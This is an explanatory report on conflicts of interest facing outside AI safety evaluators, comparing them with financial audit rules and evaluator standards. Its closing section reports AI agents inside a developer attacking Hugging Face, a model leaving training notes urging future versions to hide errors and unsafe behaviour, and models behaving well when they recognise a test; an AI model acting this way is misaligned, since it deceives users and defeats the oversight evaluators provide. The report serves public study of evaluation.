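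People who took the o3 score for the result of an independent test lacked a fact they would have wanted to know, and Epoch had signed an agreement that prevented it from telling them in time. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch favoured OpenAI.

### Free computing power

Testing a frontier model can be expensive because developers normally charge for every token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and evaluators may set tasks that take hours and repeat each one many times. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. On its home page, it names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens.

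A theft from METR gives some idea of how much a developer's free credits can be worth to an evaluator. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that attackers obtained a key to METR's account for publicly available models and used $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own researchers routinely used large volumes of tokens. A developer had granted the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have revealed the theft, and it could not yet limit spending on its keys. The stolen credits were worth more than 4% of METR's total contributions in 2024. They probably cost the developer less than their face value, but an evaluator that lost such a grant would have to replace it at the price customers pay.

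In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply Apollo Research and Transluce with the tools and computing power for their embedded assessments, according to terms quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter, thezvi.

An evaluator with enough donations could end this kind of dependence by paying for its own tokens. METR's new commitments might cover much of its use of public models. But an evaluator cannot buy access to a model that the developer has not released.

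### Access to unreleased models

With a small change, DeAngelo's model of the silent auditor also fits an unpaid evaluator, which risks losing access to the developer's next AI model rather than profit. That access may be worth more than a fee to an organisation that exists to warn people about dangerous AI. Its staff could sincerely believe that softening one sentence now will let them discover something more important next year. This reasoning is harder to recognise in oneself than greed because it may look like public spirit.

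METR and Redwood Research have acknowledged a pressure of this kind in writing their report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They said this risk shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stood by their findings. The admission is to their credit, but it shows that an evaluator that had taken no money from OpenAI was still considering how developers would react to its wording.

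Access to each frontier developer is more valuable because there are very few of them. An accounting firm that loses one client in 40 can carry on much as before. METR's frontier risk assessment in 2026 covered four companies, so losing access to one would reduce its coverage by a quarter. Developers could increase this dependence while trying to protect their secrets. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in October 2026 would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would be an inconvenience if it applied only to individual researchers, but if it applied to whole organisations, each embedded evaluator would have a single company to study.

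OpenAI's November 2026 agreements also leave valuable access for later. Transluce will begin with a limited six-week assessment. Both sides intend a second one of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and more information about how test results affect release decisions. METR has a preliminary agreement for a broader review of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have yet to agree on its scope. It is reasonable for a company to start with a small project before sharing more secrets, but Transluce and METR will be writing up their first findings while OpenAI still has to settle the terms of the next project.

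The terms of assessments so far suggest that developers have more bargaining power than evaluators. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, five business days with the Astra model, although AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

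Developers need evaluators too, because a favourable report from a respected evaluator is credible only if people think it could have been unfavourable. A company that shut METR out after a critical report would attract attention, especially now that METR is well known. METR's experience with Anthropic offers some reassurance. In May 2026 METR publicly rejected the support for one of Anthropic's safety arguments, and by November it was reviewing the next version with extensive internal data. But this is one case, and METR agreed both times that the risk was low, so it doesn't show how a developer would treat an evaluator that called its model dangerous.

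Access has at least become more formal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes an earlier period when companies gave METR computing credits and some non-public access but made no formal commitments. An evaluator can cite the written agreements of 2026 when a company falls short, but only while each agreement lasts.

### Other business with the developer

Faculty's position is unusual because Anthropic chose it, pays for its work and has a separate commercial relationship with its parent company, Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide.

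The evaluation fee may therefore be a poor guide to how much Accenture has at stake. New York's garages had far more to gain from repairs than from an $11 emissions test, and Accenture may similarly earn more by helping companies adopt Anthropic's products than by examining their safety. A damaging report from Faculty could hurt Anthropic's sales and, with them, part of Accenture's own business. Accounting firms had a similar conflict when they sold consulting to the companies they audited. Research on those consulting fees suggests that any leniency from Faculty would be most likely in judging whether Anthropic's safeguards are good enough, because no one could prove that it had been generous. Faculty would find it harder to hide a plain failure that others might soon discover.

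Unlike a small nonprofit, Accenture has many other clients, so it would survive losing Anthropic's business, and a scandal over a dishonest safety report could lose it work elsewhere. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Faculty's independence depends largely on whether its staff answer to managers whose results rely on the alliance with Anthropic. Even when a large firm has a strong interest in its reputation, the people responsible for one account can have a stronger interest in keeping the client happy.

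### Shares and takeover offers

Two competing developers have shown a financial interest in Goodfire, which builds tools for analysing what happens inside AI models. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). The news outlet The Information later put Anthropic's contribution at $1 million and reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire in the summer of 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of that report, a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took part in the discussions. The two sides did not reach a deal, and in November OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four embedded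 assessors.

Anthropic's investment is probably too small to affect what Goodfire finds. Any awkwardness would come from a competitor of OpenAI owning part of a company with deep access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's interest in taking over Goodfire could matter more. Goodfire's shareholders now know roughly what OpenAI might pay for the company, and the assessment lets Goodfire show a possible buyer what its tools can do, so it may be reluctant to publish a report that embarrasses OpenAI.

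But Goodfire did not sell. Its managers reportedly thought it could be worth more in the long run as an independent company selling to several developers. Having several customers would make Goodfire less dependent on OpenAI, though its income would still come from the industry it examines. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI, but he welcomes the extra help. His view seems sensible, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. The ties would become a serious problem if OpenAI cited Goodfire's findings to outsiders as proof that its models were safe.

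Takeovers can also shrink the supply of auditors. Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* relays another report by The Information that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm known for auditing cryptocurrency projects. The firm had already worked with OpenAI on a security initiative. After a sale, Trail of Bits could no longer audit OpenAI independently, and OpenAI's competitors would be unlikely to let it audit them.

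### Donors with interests of their own

An evaluator funded by donations instead of fees depends on its donors. METR's published list of supporters includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. With this many sources, METR should be able to survive the loss of any one, as long as no single donor provides most of the money. The list does not give amounts, so it cannot be used to check whether one does.

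A donor can have a financial stake in the company that its grantee assesses. In September 2026 the newsletter writer Kevin Bass accused METR of this kind of conflict of interest in a post that drew nearly five million views. He claimed that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the claim but did not verify it.

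Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, and later put the holding at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR's website names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures among its supporters, but the list ends with "many others", so either could still have given money.

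Moskovitz answers the charge of self-enrichment better than the question of independence. A foundation that holds a developer's shares can give away more if the developer prospers, and its staff may care about that even if nobody profits personally. For this to distort a safety report, the foundation would have to care more about its assets than about the safety work it funds, and the evaluator would have to know this and adjust its findings. That is possible, but the link is far weaker than a direct payment from the developer. An evaluator can help readers judge this risk by disclosing how much of its funding comes from donors with large holdings in the companies it assesses.

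A donor's beliefs could also bias an evaluator against developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters often regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Donors who think this way might prefer evaluators who find that AI is dangerous. Bass accuses METR of the opposite bias, in Anthropic's favour, but either kind of donor could give an outsider a reason to doubt an evaluator.

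Donors can also influence which risks evaluators study. Founders Pledge describes a $500,000 grant to the research nonprofit FAR.AI for evaluations of how AI models manipulate people, and a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for related work. The grants don't require a particular result, but evaluators have limited staff, so a risk that doesn't interest donors may get little attention even if every published finding is sound.

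### People who move between developers and evaluators

Several leading figures in the field used to work for companies that evaluators now examine. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Brundage, the founder of AVERI, led OpenAI's policy research and its AGI readiness team, which studied how prepared the world was for AI that matches human abilities. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Goodfire, has described Goodfire's team as drawn from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

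A former employee may be too sympathetic to old colleagues, or may hold a grudge, but also knows where to look for problems. Barnes told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop tests for AI models. She had also been one of the company's more openly critical employees. Her past employment ties her to OpenAI, but it would be hard to argue that this makes her likely to be lenient.

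The hope of a future job at an AI company could be a bigger problem, because it can give evaluators something to lose even when their employer refuses all company money. AI companies pay far more than most employers of independent experts. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reports that US professors of philosophy, politics and economics earn median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. He thinks the chance to see the most advanced systems may attract people even more than the money. His examples are academics and a former White House adviser, not evaluators, but evaluators have rarer skills and compete in the same market. Barnes has complained that rising pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier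 AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators rely on a developer's employees, whose jobs depend on the developer, to explain its records and tell them where to look for problems. This dependence became a public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

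Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI first said, on 1 October, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers published their own account a week later, along with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. According to him, talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

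Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he took this to suggest he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang argued that the firings signalled to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

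OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations and that it was finalising contracts with assessors.

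Outsiders have no good way to decide between these accounts. OpenAI gave no details of the breach, saying it usually keeps employment matters private, and the three researchers had an obvious interest in defending their conduct. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, some of which could be dangerous in the wrong hands. But employees who don't know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. Balesni said in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. His report of their fears is secondhand, and OpenAI disputed his account of the firings.

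Korbak had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but the company signed its agreement with METR the following month. All three researchers criticised the new programme, which they saw as a retreat from Altman's September promise to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

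## Which appointment and payment rules protect independence?

A developer has power over an evaluator if it can choose, pay or drop it. In most AI evaluations today the developer can do at least two of these, and it can drop an evaluator without a confrontation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms under which Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. If OpenAI dislikes the result, it can decline to sign another agreement.

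Some other industries let the auditee pay the auditor but restrict what else the auditee can do, while others have someone else choose or pay the auditor.

### The company pays, under restrictions

The collapse of the energy company Enron strongly influenced the American rules for company auditors. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen removed him from its Enron work in early 2001.

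Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, blame the consulting fees, arguing that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The fees were certainly a temptation, but even without them Andersen would have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose, and Enron's managers could still have complained about Bass.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which left companies paying for their own audits but took the choice of auditor away from managers. A listed company's audit committee now appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. Its members are directors who may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The Act also bans auditors from selling several services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, valuations and internal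 auditing. Auditors can still give most tax advice if the audit committee approves it first.

The Act also limits familiarity between auditors and the companies they audit. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both hand over their roles after five years. An audit firm also can't audit a company if its chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for the firm during the previous year. This cooling-off period makes it harder for a company to reward a lenient auditor with a top job, or to be audited by its finance chief's recent colleagues.

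American companies can still dismiss their auditors, but securities rules that predate the Act require a listed company to announce any change of auditor within four business days and to report any serious disagreements it had with the old one over roughly the previous two years. The departing auditor then files a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account.

In the European Union, shareholders appoint a listed company's auditor, normally from a shortlist that the audit committee draws up after a tender. A company can dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which don't include differences of opinion about accounting or audit procedures. Under a regulation that took effect in 2016, companies must also change audit firms, not just partners, after ten years. National governments can extend this limit to 20 years if the company holds a public tender. An auditor's fees for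 other permitted services to a client can't exceed 70% of its average audit fee from that client over the previous three years.

AI developers could easily copy much of this. A developer could let directors who have no part in launching products choose the evaluator, and announce publicly when an evaluator leaves. But the arrangement would be weaker for AI because directors represent shareholders. An audit committee works for shareholders too, but they are the main readers of the accounts and lose money if the accounts are false. The people most exposed to a dangerous AI model may own no shares in the company that built it, so directors who faithfully served shareholders might still prefer an evaluator that didn't delay a profitable launch.

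### Does changing auditors help?

A new auditor has no friendships or earlier approval to protect, but it knows less about the company. In 2003 the US Government Accountability Office studied mandatory changes of audit firm, which the US has never adopted. Most of the largest audit firms told it that the first year of an audit would cost them at least 20% more than later years. These firms had an interest in keeping their clients, but first-year audits almost certainly do cost more.

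Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015) found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* that newly appointed firms worked longer hours for lower fees in their first year, then charged more. By their measures, audit quality was lower in a firm's first three years than later. Losing the previous auditor's knowledge of the company seems to have outweighed the benefit of a fresh view, at least for a while.

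Rotating the audit partner but not the firm keeps most of the knowledge inside the firm. In a study of Chinese companies, *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang found that auditors corrected more errors in companies' draft accounts during a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. The new partner might notice problems the old one had stopped seeing, and the departing partner had reason to put the files in order because a colleague would soon read them.

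For frontier AI, the evidence favours rotating individual reviewers before rotating evaluator organisations. METR's second review of Anthropic's risk argument benefited from its first, and few equally qualified evaluators could replace it. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to move on from a single AI company after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies must. But there are only a handful of developers and not many more evaluators, so the same organisations would soon return to the same developers. A second team from the same evaluator could provide some of the fresh perspective with less disruption, if its members were free to contradict their colleagues.

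### Why a 15% limit on fees doesn't fit frontier AI

Accountants also limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client. Under the EU regulation, the limit for a listed company, bank or insurer is 15% of the auditor's total fees. If a client exceeds that limit for three years running, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards. If the fees stay above the limit, the committee decides whether the auditor can stay, for two more years at most. Under the international ethics code for accountants, which uses the same percentage, a firm must normally give up the client after five years above the limit.

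An AI evaluator would exceed this limit even if it worked for much of the industry. With five clients paying equal fees, it would get 20% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven such clients to get below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Unequal fees would raise the largest client's share. If one of five clients paid twice as much as each of the others, that client would supply a third of the total.

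If the limit were based on total income, evaluators could meet it more easily by raising money elsewhere. An evaluator with five equal clients could keep each within 15% by getting at least a quarter of its income from donors, governments or other customers. With four clients, it would need at least 40%. Such a limit might be a reasonable target, but making it a condition of entry would favour big consulting firms. Accenture could pass easily because Anthropic's payments are small relative to its total revenue, even though the two companies have a business alliance. METR would also pass because it takes no fees from developers, but it would still need their permission to study unreleased models.

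### Someone else chooses the auditor

After the 2008 financial crash, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to stop banks from choosing who rated some of their riskiest products. Senator Al Franken's amendment of May 2010 covered structured finance, in which a bank bundles many loans and sells claims on the payments. A new board, with investors' representatives in the majority, would have assigned a rating agency to each new product. The board could have used a lottery or any other method that ignored the bank's preference, and it could have given more work to agencies with better records. The bank would still have paid for the assigned rating, and could have bought further ratings from any agency it chose.

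The amendment was dropped in negotiations with the House of Representatives. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea and then set up an assignment system unless it decided that an alternative would serve investors better. SEC staff reported in December 2012 without recommending a particular system, and the agency held a public discussion the following May but never put an assignment system into effect. Critics had argued that rating agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might think the government had endorsed an assigned rating. It was also unclear how a board would measure accuracy, since ratings can seem accurate for years before a crash.

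Franken's board was never tried, so none of this proves that assignment fails. In Gujarat, random assignment was part of a package that made pollution audits far more truthful. Scholl's objection is specific to AI, where some proposals rely on private verifiers competing to improve the science of measuring safety. He argues that random assignment would destroy their incentive to do so. Franken's board could have reduced this problem by rewarding good performance, but a board for AI would struggle to recognise good performance, because a judgement that a model poses little risk of catastrophe can't be scored quickly.

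A board that assigned evaluators by lottery would also have few to draw from in frontier AI. Suppose three organisations could properly assess whether a model helps people to build biological weapons. If one had recently advised the developer and another had no staff free, only one would be left. The board would also need legal power to make the developer give the assigned evaluator access, or a binding promise from the developer to do so. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who reviews them.

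### Someone else pays

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors.

One proposal would have each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund. Its 2025 figures put the top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. The proposal compares this with what a large American company pays for its financial audit. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set entry requirements for assessors and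 give them a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

Under the plan, an assessor would not directly risk losing a fee by writing a harsh report, but developers' money could still compromise independence. Contributions would be voluntary unless a law required them, so a company could threaten to leave. They would also be uneven. If one company gave $50 million and four others gave $10 million each, more than half of the fund would come from a single contributor. The fund's administrators would know how much they would lose if that company left, even if it never threatened to. The fund also couldn't give the assessor it chose access to a model.

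A compulsory levy would stop developers from threatening to take their money elsewhere. Companies listed in the US already fund their auditors' regulator this way, and none can stop paying because it dislikes an inspection report. But a levy would give developers reason to lobby whoever sets it. A body that depends on politicians for its budget or legal powers may also be more cautious with a company they admire, or harsher on one they dislike. The same applies to state evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute. Its funding comes from taxpayers and does not depend on developers' goodwill, but a new minister can change its priorities, and where testing is voluntary it still needs the developer's permission for access.

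Insurers have a stronger incentive than most to assess risk accurately, because they lose money when they underestimate it. Koivula and Tlaie describe a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 that killed one person and injured several. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which was the beginning of the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. AI insurers could charge less to companies that pass a credible assessment.

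But an insurer worries about what it might have to pay, which can be far less than the harm. If a policy covers losses up to $100 million, the insurer loses no more from a $10 billion disaster than from a $100 million one, so it has little financial reason to check safeguards that matter only in the larger disaster. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that AI's most serious risks, unlike a boiler explosion, are global and may hit everyone at once, and they conclude that insurance needs strong liability laws behind it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, because a developer gains nothing from an insurer's scrutiny of risks the policy excludes.

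Donations need no new law and have paid for much of the field so far. Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable to support it at a larger scale. Donations also give an evaluator no right to enter a developer's offices.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded AI evaluation, 2026 | The developer | The developer, or donors if the evaluator refuses fees | The developer, by ending or not renewing access | Future access and contracts |
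| US listed-company audit | Independent directors | The company | Independent directors, with public notice | The audit fee |
| EU listed-company audit | Shareholders, after a tender | The company | Shareholders, on proper grounds only | The audit fee, until the firm must rotate |
| Franken's plan for credit ratings | A public board | The bank selling the product | The board, by assigning less work | The board's measure of good performance |
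| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers together | The fund | Large contributors, and developers' consent to access |
| State evaluator | The government | Taxpayers or a levy | The government | Political priorities, and access where it is voluntary |
| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer | Attention only to insured losses |
| Donor-funded evaluator | The evaluator, if the developer agrees | Donors | Donors can end funding, developers can end access | Both |

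In the table, only the government could hold all three powers without the developer's agreement, and only if a law gave it access. Changing only who pays would still leave the developer with a veto. A pooled fund would protect independence much better if developers had to admit whichever assessor it chose.

### Who checks the auditors?

Appointment rules remove reasons for auditors to be lenient, but they don't show whether an auditor did the work. American accountants used to review one another, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a nonprofit body called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has registered and inspected the auditors of listed companies. It can fine them or bar them from practice. The SEC appoints its five board members and approves its budget and standards.

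The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose a sample of audits, partly at random but mostly by risk, and concentrate on the parts most likely to have gone wrong. They read the auditor's working papers and question the team to see whether it had enough evidence for its opinion. The published report describes the failures without naming the clients. The PCAOB publishes its criticisms of the firm's overall quality controls only if the firm doesn't fix them within a year.

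In 2023, inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits examined. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. For the four largest US firms, it fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors look for audits that are more likely to have problems, and an unsupported opinion can still be right, so these figures don't show what share of all audits were bad or how many companies published false accounts. Still, these failures occurred even though the auditors had licences, detailed standards and a century of professional practice behind them, and knew that an inspector might read their files.

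It is harder to establish whether inspection improves audits, because a regulator inspects nearly all auditors in its own country. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, therefore compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies in countries that let PCAOB inspectors in with those in countries that refused. Auditors exposed to inspection gave more warnings that a company might fail and reported more weaknesses in companies' financial controls. The countries differed in other ways, so this study is less conclusive than the Gujarat experiment, but both suggest that auditors behave better when someone may repeat or review their work.

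Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. One PCAOB employee passed on information while hoping for a job at KPMG. The firm then reviewed some of the files again. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty over this and over cheating in internal training exams.

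An oversight body also needs political support to survive. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The provision failed only because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in that kind of bill. That July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chair, and in January 2026 the SEC named a replacement and three other new board members. The PCAOB kept its legal powers, but its critics nearly closed it without any new evidence that auditors no longer needed inspecting.

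Brundage and colleagues nevertheless take it as a model. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors. Until such a body exists, companies, donors, investors and insurers would pay for independent studies of how good the audits are.

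Such a body could examine every frontier AI audit, because there would be so few. It would need access to the developers' confidential information as well as the auditors' notes. Staffing it would be difficult because its inspectors would have to know as much as the evaluators, and in a field this small they would often be checking former colleagues. KPMG's case suggests that the inspectors should have a cooling-off period too.

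### The evaluators' own rules

AEF-1, which evaluators wrote themselves, is currently the closest thing to a common rulebook. It is about 19 pages long and comes with a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum planned to release a new standard at its launch event, with speakers from Transluce, METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the research organisation RAND. According to NPR, the forum's chair is Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance.

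AEF-1 requires that the company under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". It also requires the evaluator to have clearly disclosed any relevant conflicts of interest. One question on the checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor. The evaluator must also disclose any shares that a competitor holds in it.

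Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these questions leave large gaps. The employment question covers only the present, so an evaluator who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years. In one of his examples, a member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". In another, Tom Cunningham worked on METR's report on several frontier developers after leaving one of them, OpenAI, and the report's checklist doesn't mention his previous employment there.

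His source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures page, so METR disclosed them even though the checklist question didn't require it. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers both cases. But under a general duty, the evaluator decides what counts as relevant, and people are poor judges of their own bias. A question about jobs held in the past four years, or job offers under discussion, leaves the evaluator less to decide.

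Bak-Coleman also points out that the rule on control concerns the developer under evaluation, so it wouldn't by itself stop a rival from controlling the evaluator. His example is Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, which Goodfire would have to disclose under AEF-1 if Anthropic still holds the shares, though he has no evidence that Anthropic controls the company. He adds that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' hope of future access and doesn't make them disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. A disclosure form can't solve the access problem, because it doesn't change who decides whether an evaluator is invited back.

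The evaluators' public letter asks for more. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared on 18 September, six days after Anthropic's chief executive promised to embed outside evaluators. More than 100 people had signed it in a personal capacity, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations, and by October Reuters counted more than 200. Its signatories ask for at least the following:

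- Frontier developers shouldn't own or govern an embedded evaluator, or have other significant commercial business with it. The evaluator should keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce its conflicts of interest, and accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.
- Each developer should embed several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
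- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak promptly and without a filter to the company's board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Developers shouldn't retaliate, including through lawsuits, when evaluators choose reasonable methods or reach unflattering conclusions. Funding arrangements should give evaluators confidence that their money will continue.
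- Evaluators should get access equivalent to that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

Faculty's appointment at Anthropic seems to fail the condition on other business because of the alliance with Accenture. The fee itself is acceptable, provided that it doesn't depend on what Faculty finds. The letter's signatories accept that the developer pays the evaluator, and they don't ask for someone else to choose it. They also say that their list is incomplete and that such conditions should increasingly be codified and enforced. A developer can currently ignore the letter without breaking any rule.

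Protection against retaliation is the hardest demand to enforce while the developer controls renewal, because a company can let a four-month agreement lapse and give a good reason, such as a change in research priorities. Adopting the American rule on departing auditors would add little burden. The developer would have to announce an evaluator's departure and disclose any serious disagreement between them, and the evaluator could publicly dispute the developer's explanation.

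## How much do auditors of AI developers get to examine?

Even an evaluator that is financially independent of the developer can report only on what the developer lets it examine. The scope of an assessment is the range of risks, models and company practices it covers. Its depth is how closely the evaluator can examine them, which depends on access, time and team size. A team that studies one training run for months may learn nothing about the company's security, while a team that spends a day in every department may not have time to check anything properly.

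Companies can make a narrow audit sound broad. In 2020 HireVue, which sells software that assesses job applicants, hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing to check the software for bias. In January 2021 HireVue announced that its assessments had done well on fairness. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and wrote in Fast Company that it covered one specific use of the software. It left out the facial analysis and the predictions of employee performance, which had drawn most of the criticism. HireVue said at the time that it was dropping facial analysis from new assessments, and the auditor may have done good work on the part it saw. But a job applicant who read the announcement could easily have thought the auditor had cleared the whole product.

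### What a test of the finished model leaves out

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a frontier model only in its final form, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, developers use models for their own work long before releasing them, and a misaligned model could do damage then, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Third, a model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

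Apollo sells the alternative, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but events in 2026 support it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI, and the problem arose long before a final test would have taken place. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions another case, which OpenAI disclosed, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An auditor with the training records could read those notes, but might never learn of them by questioning only the released model.

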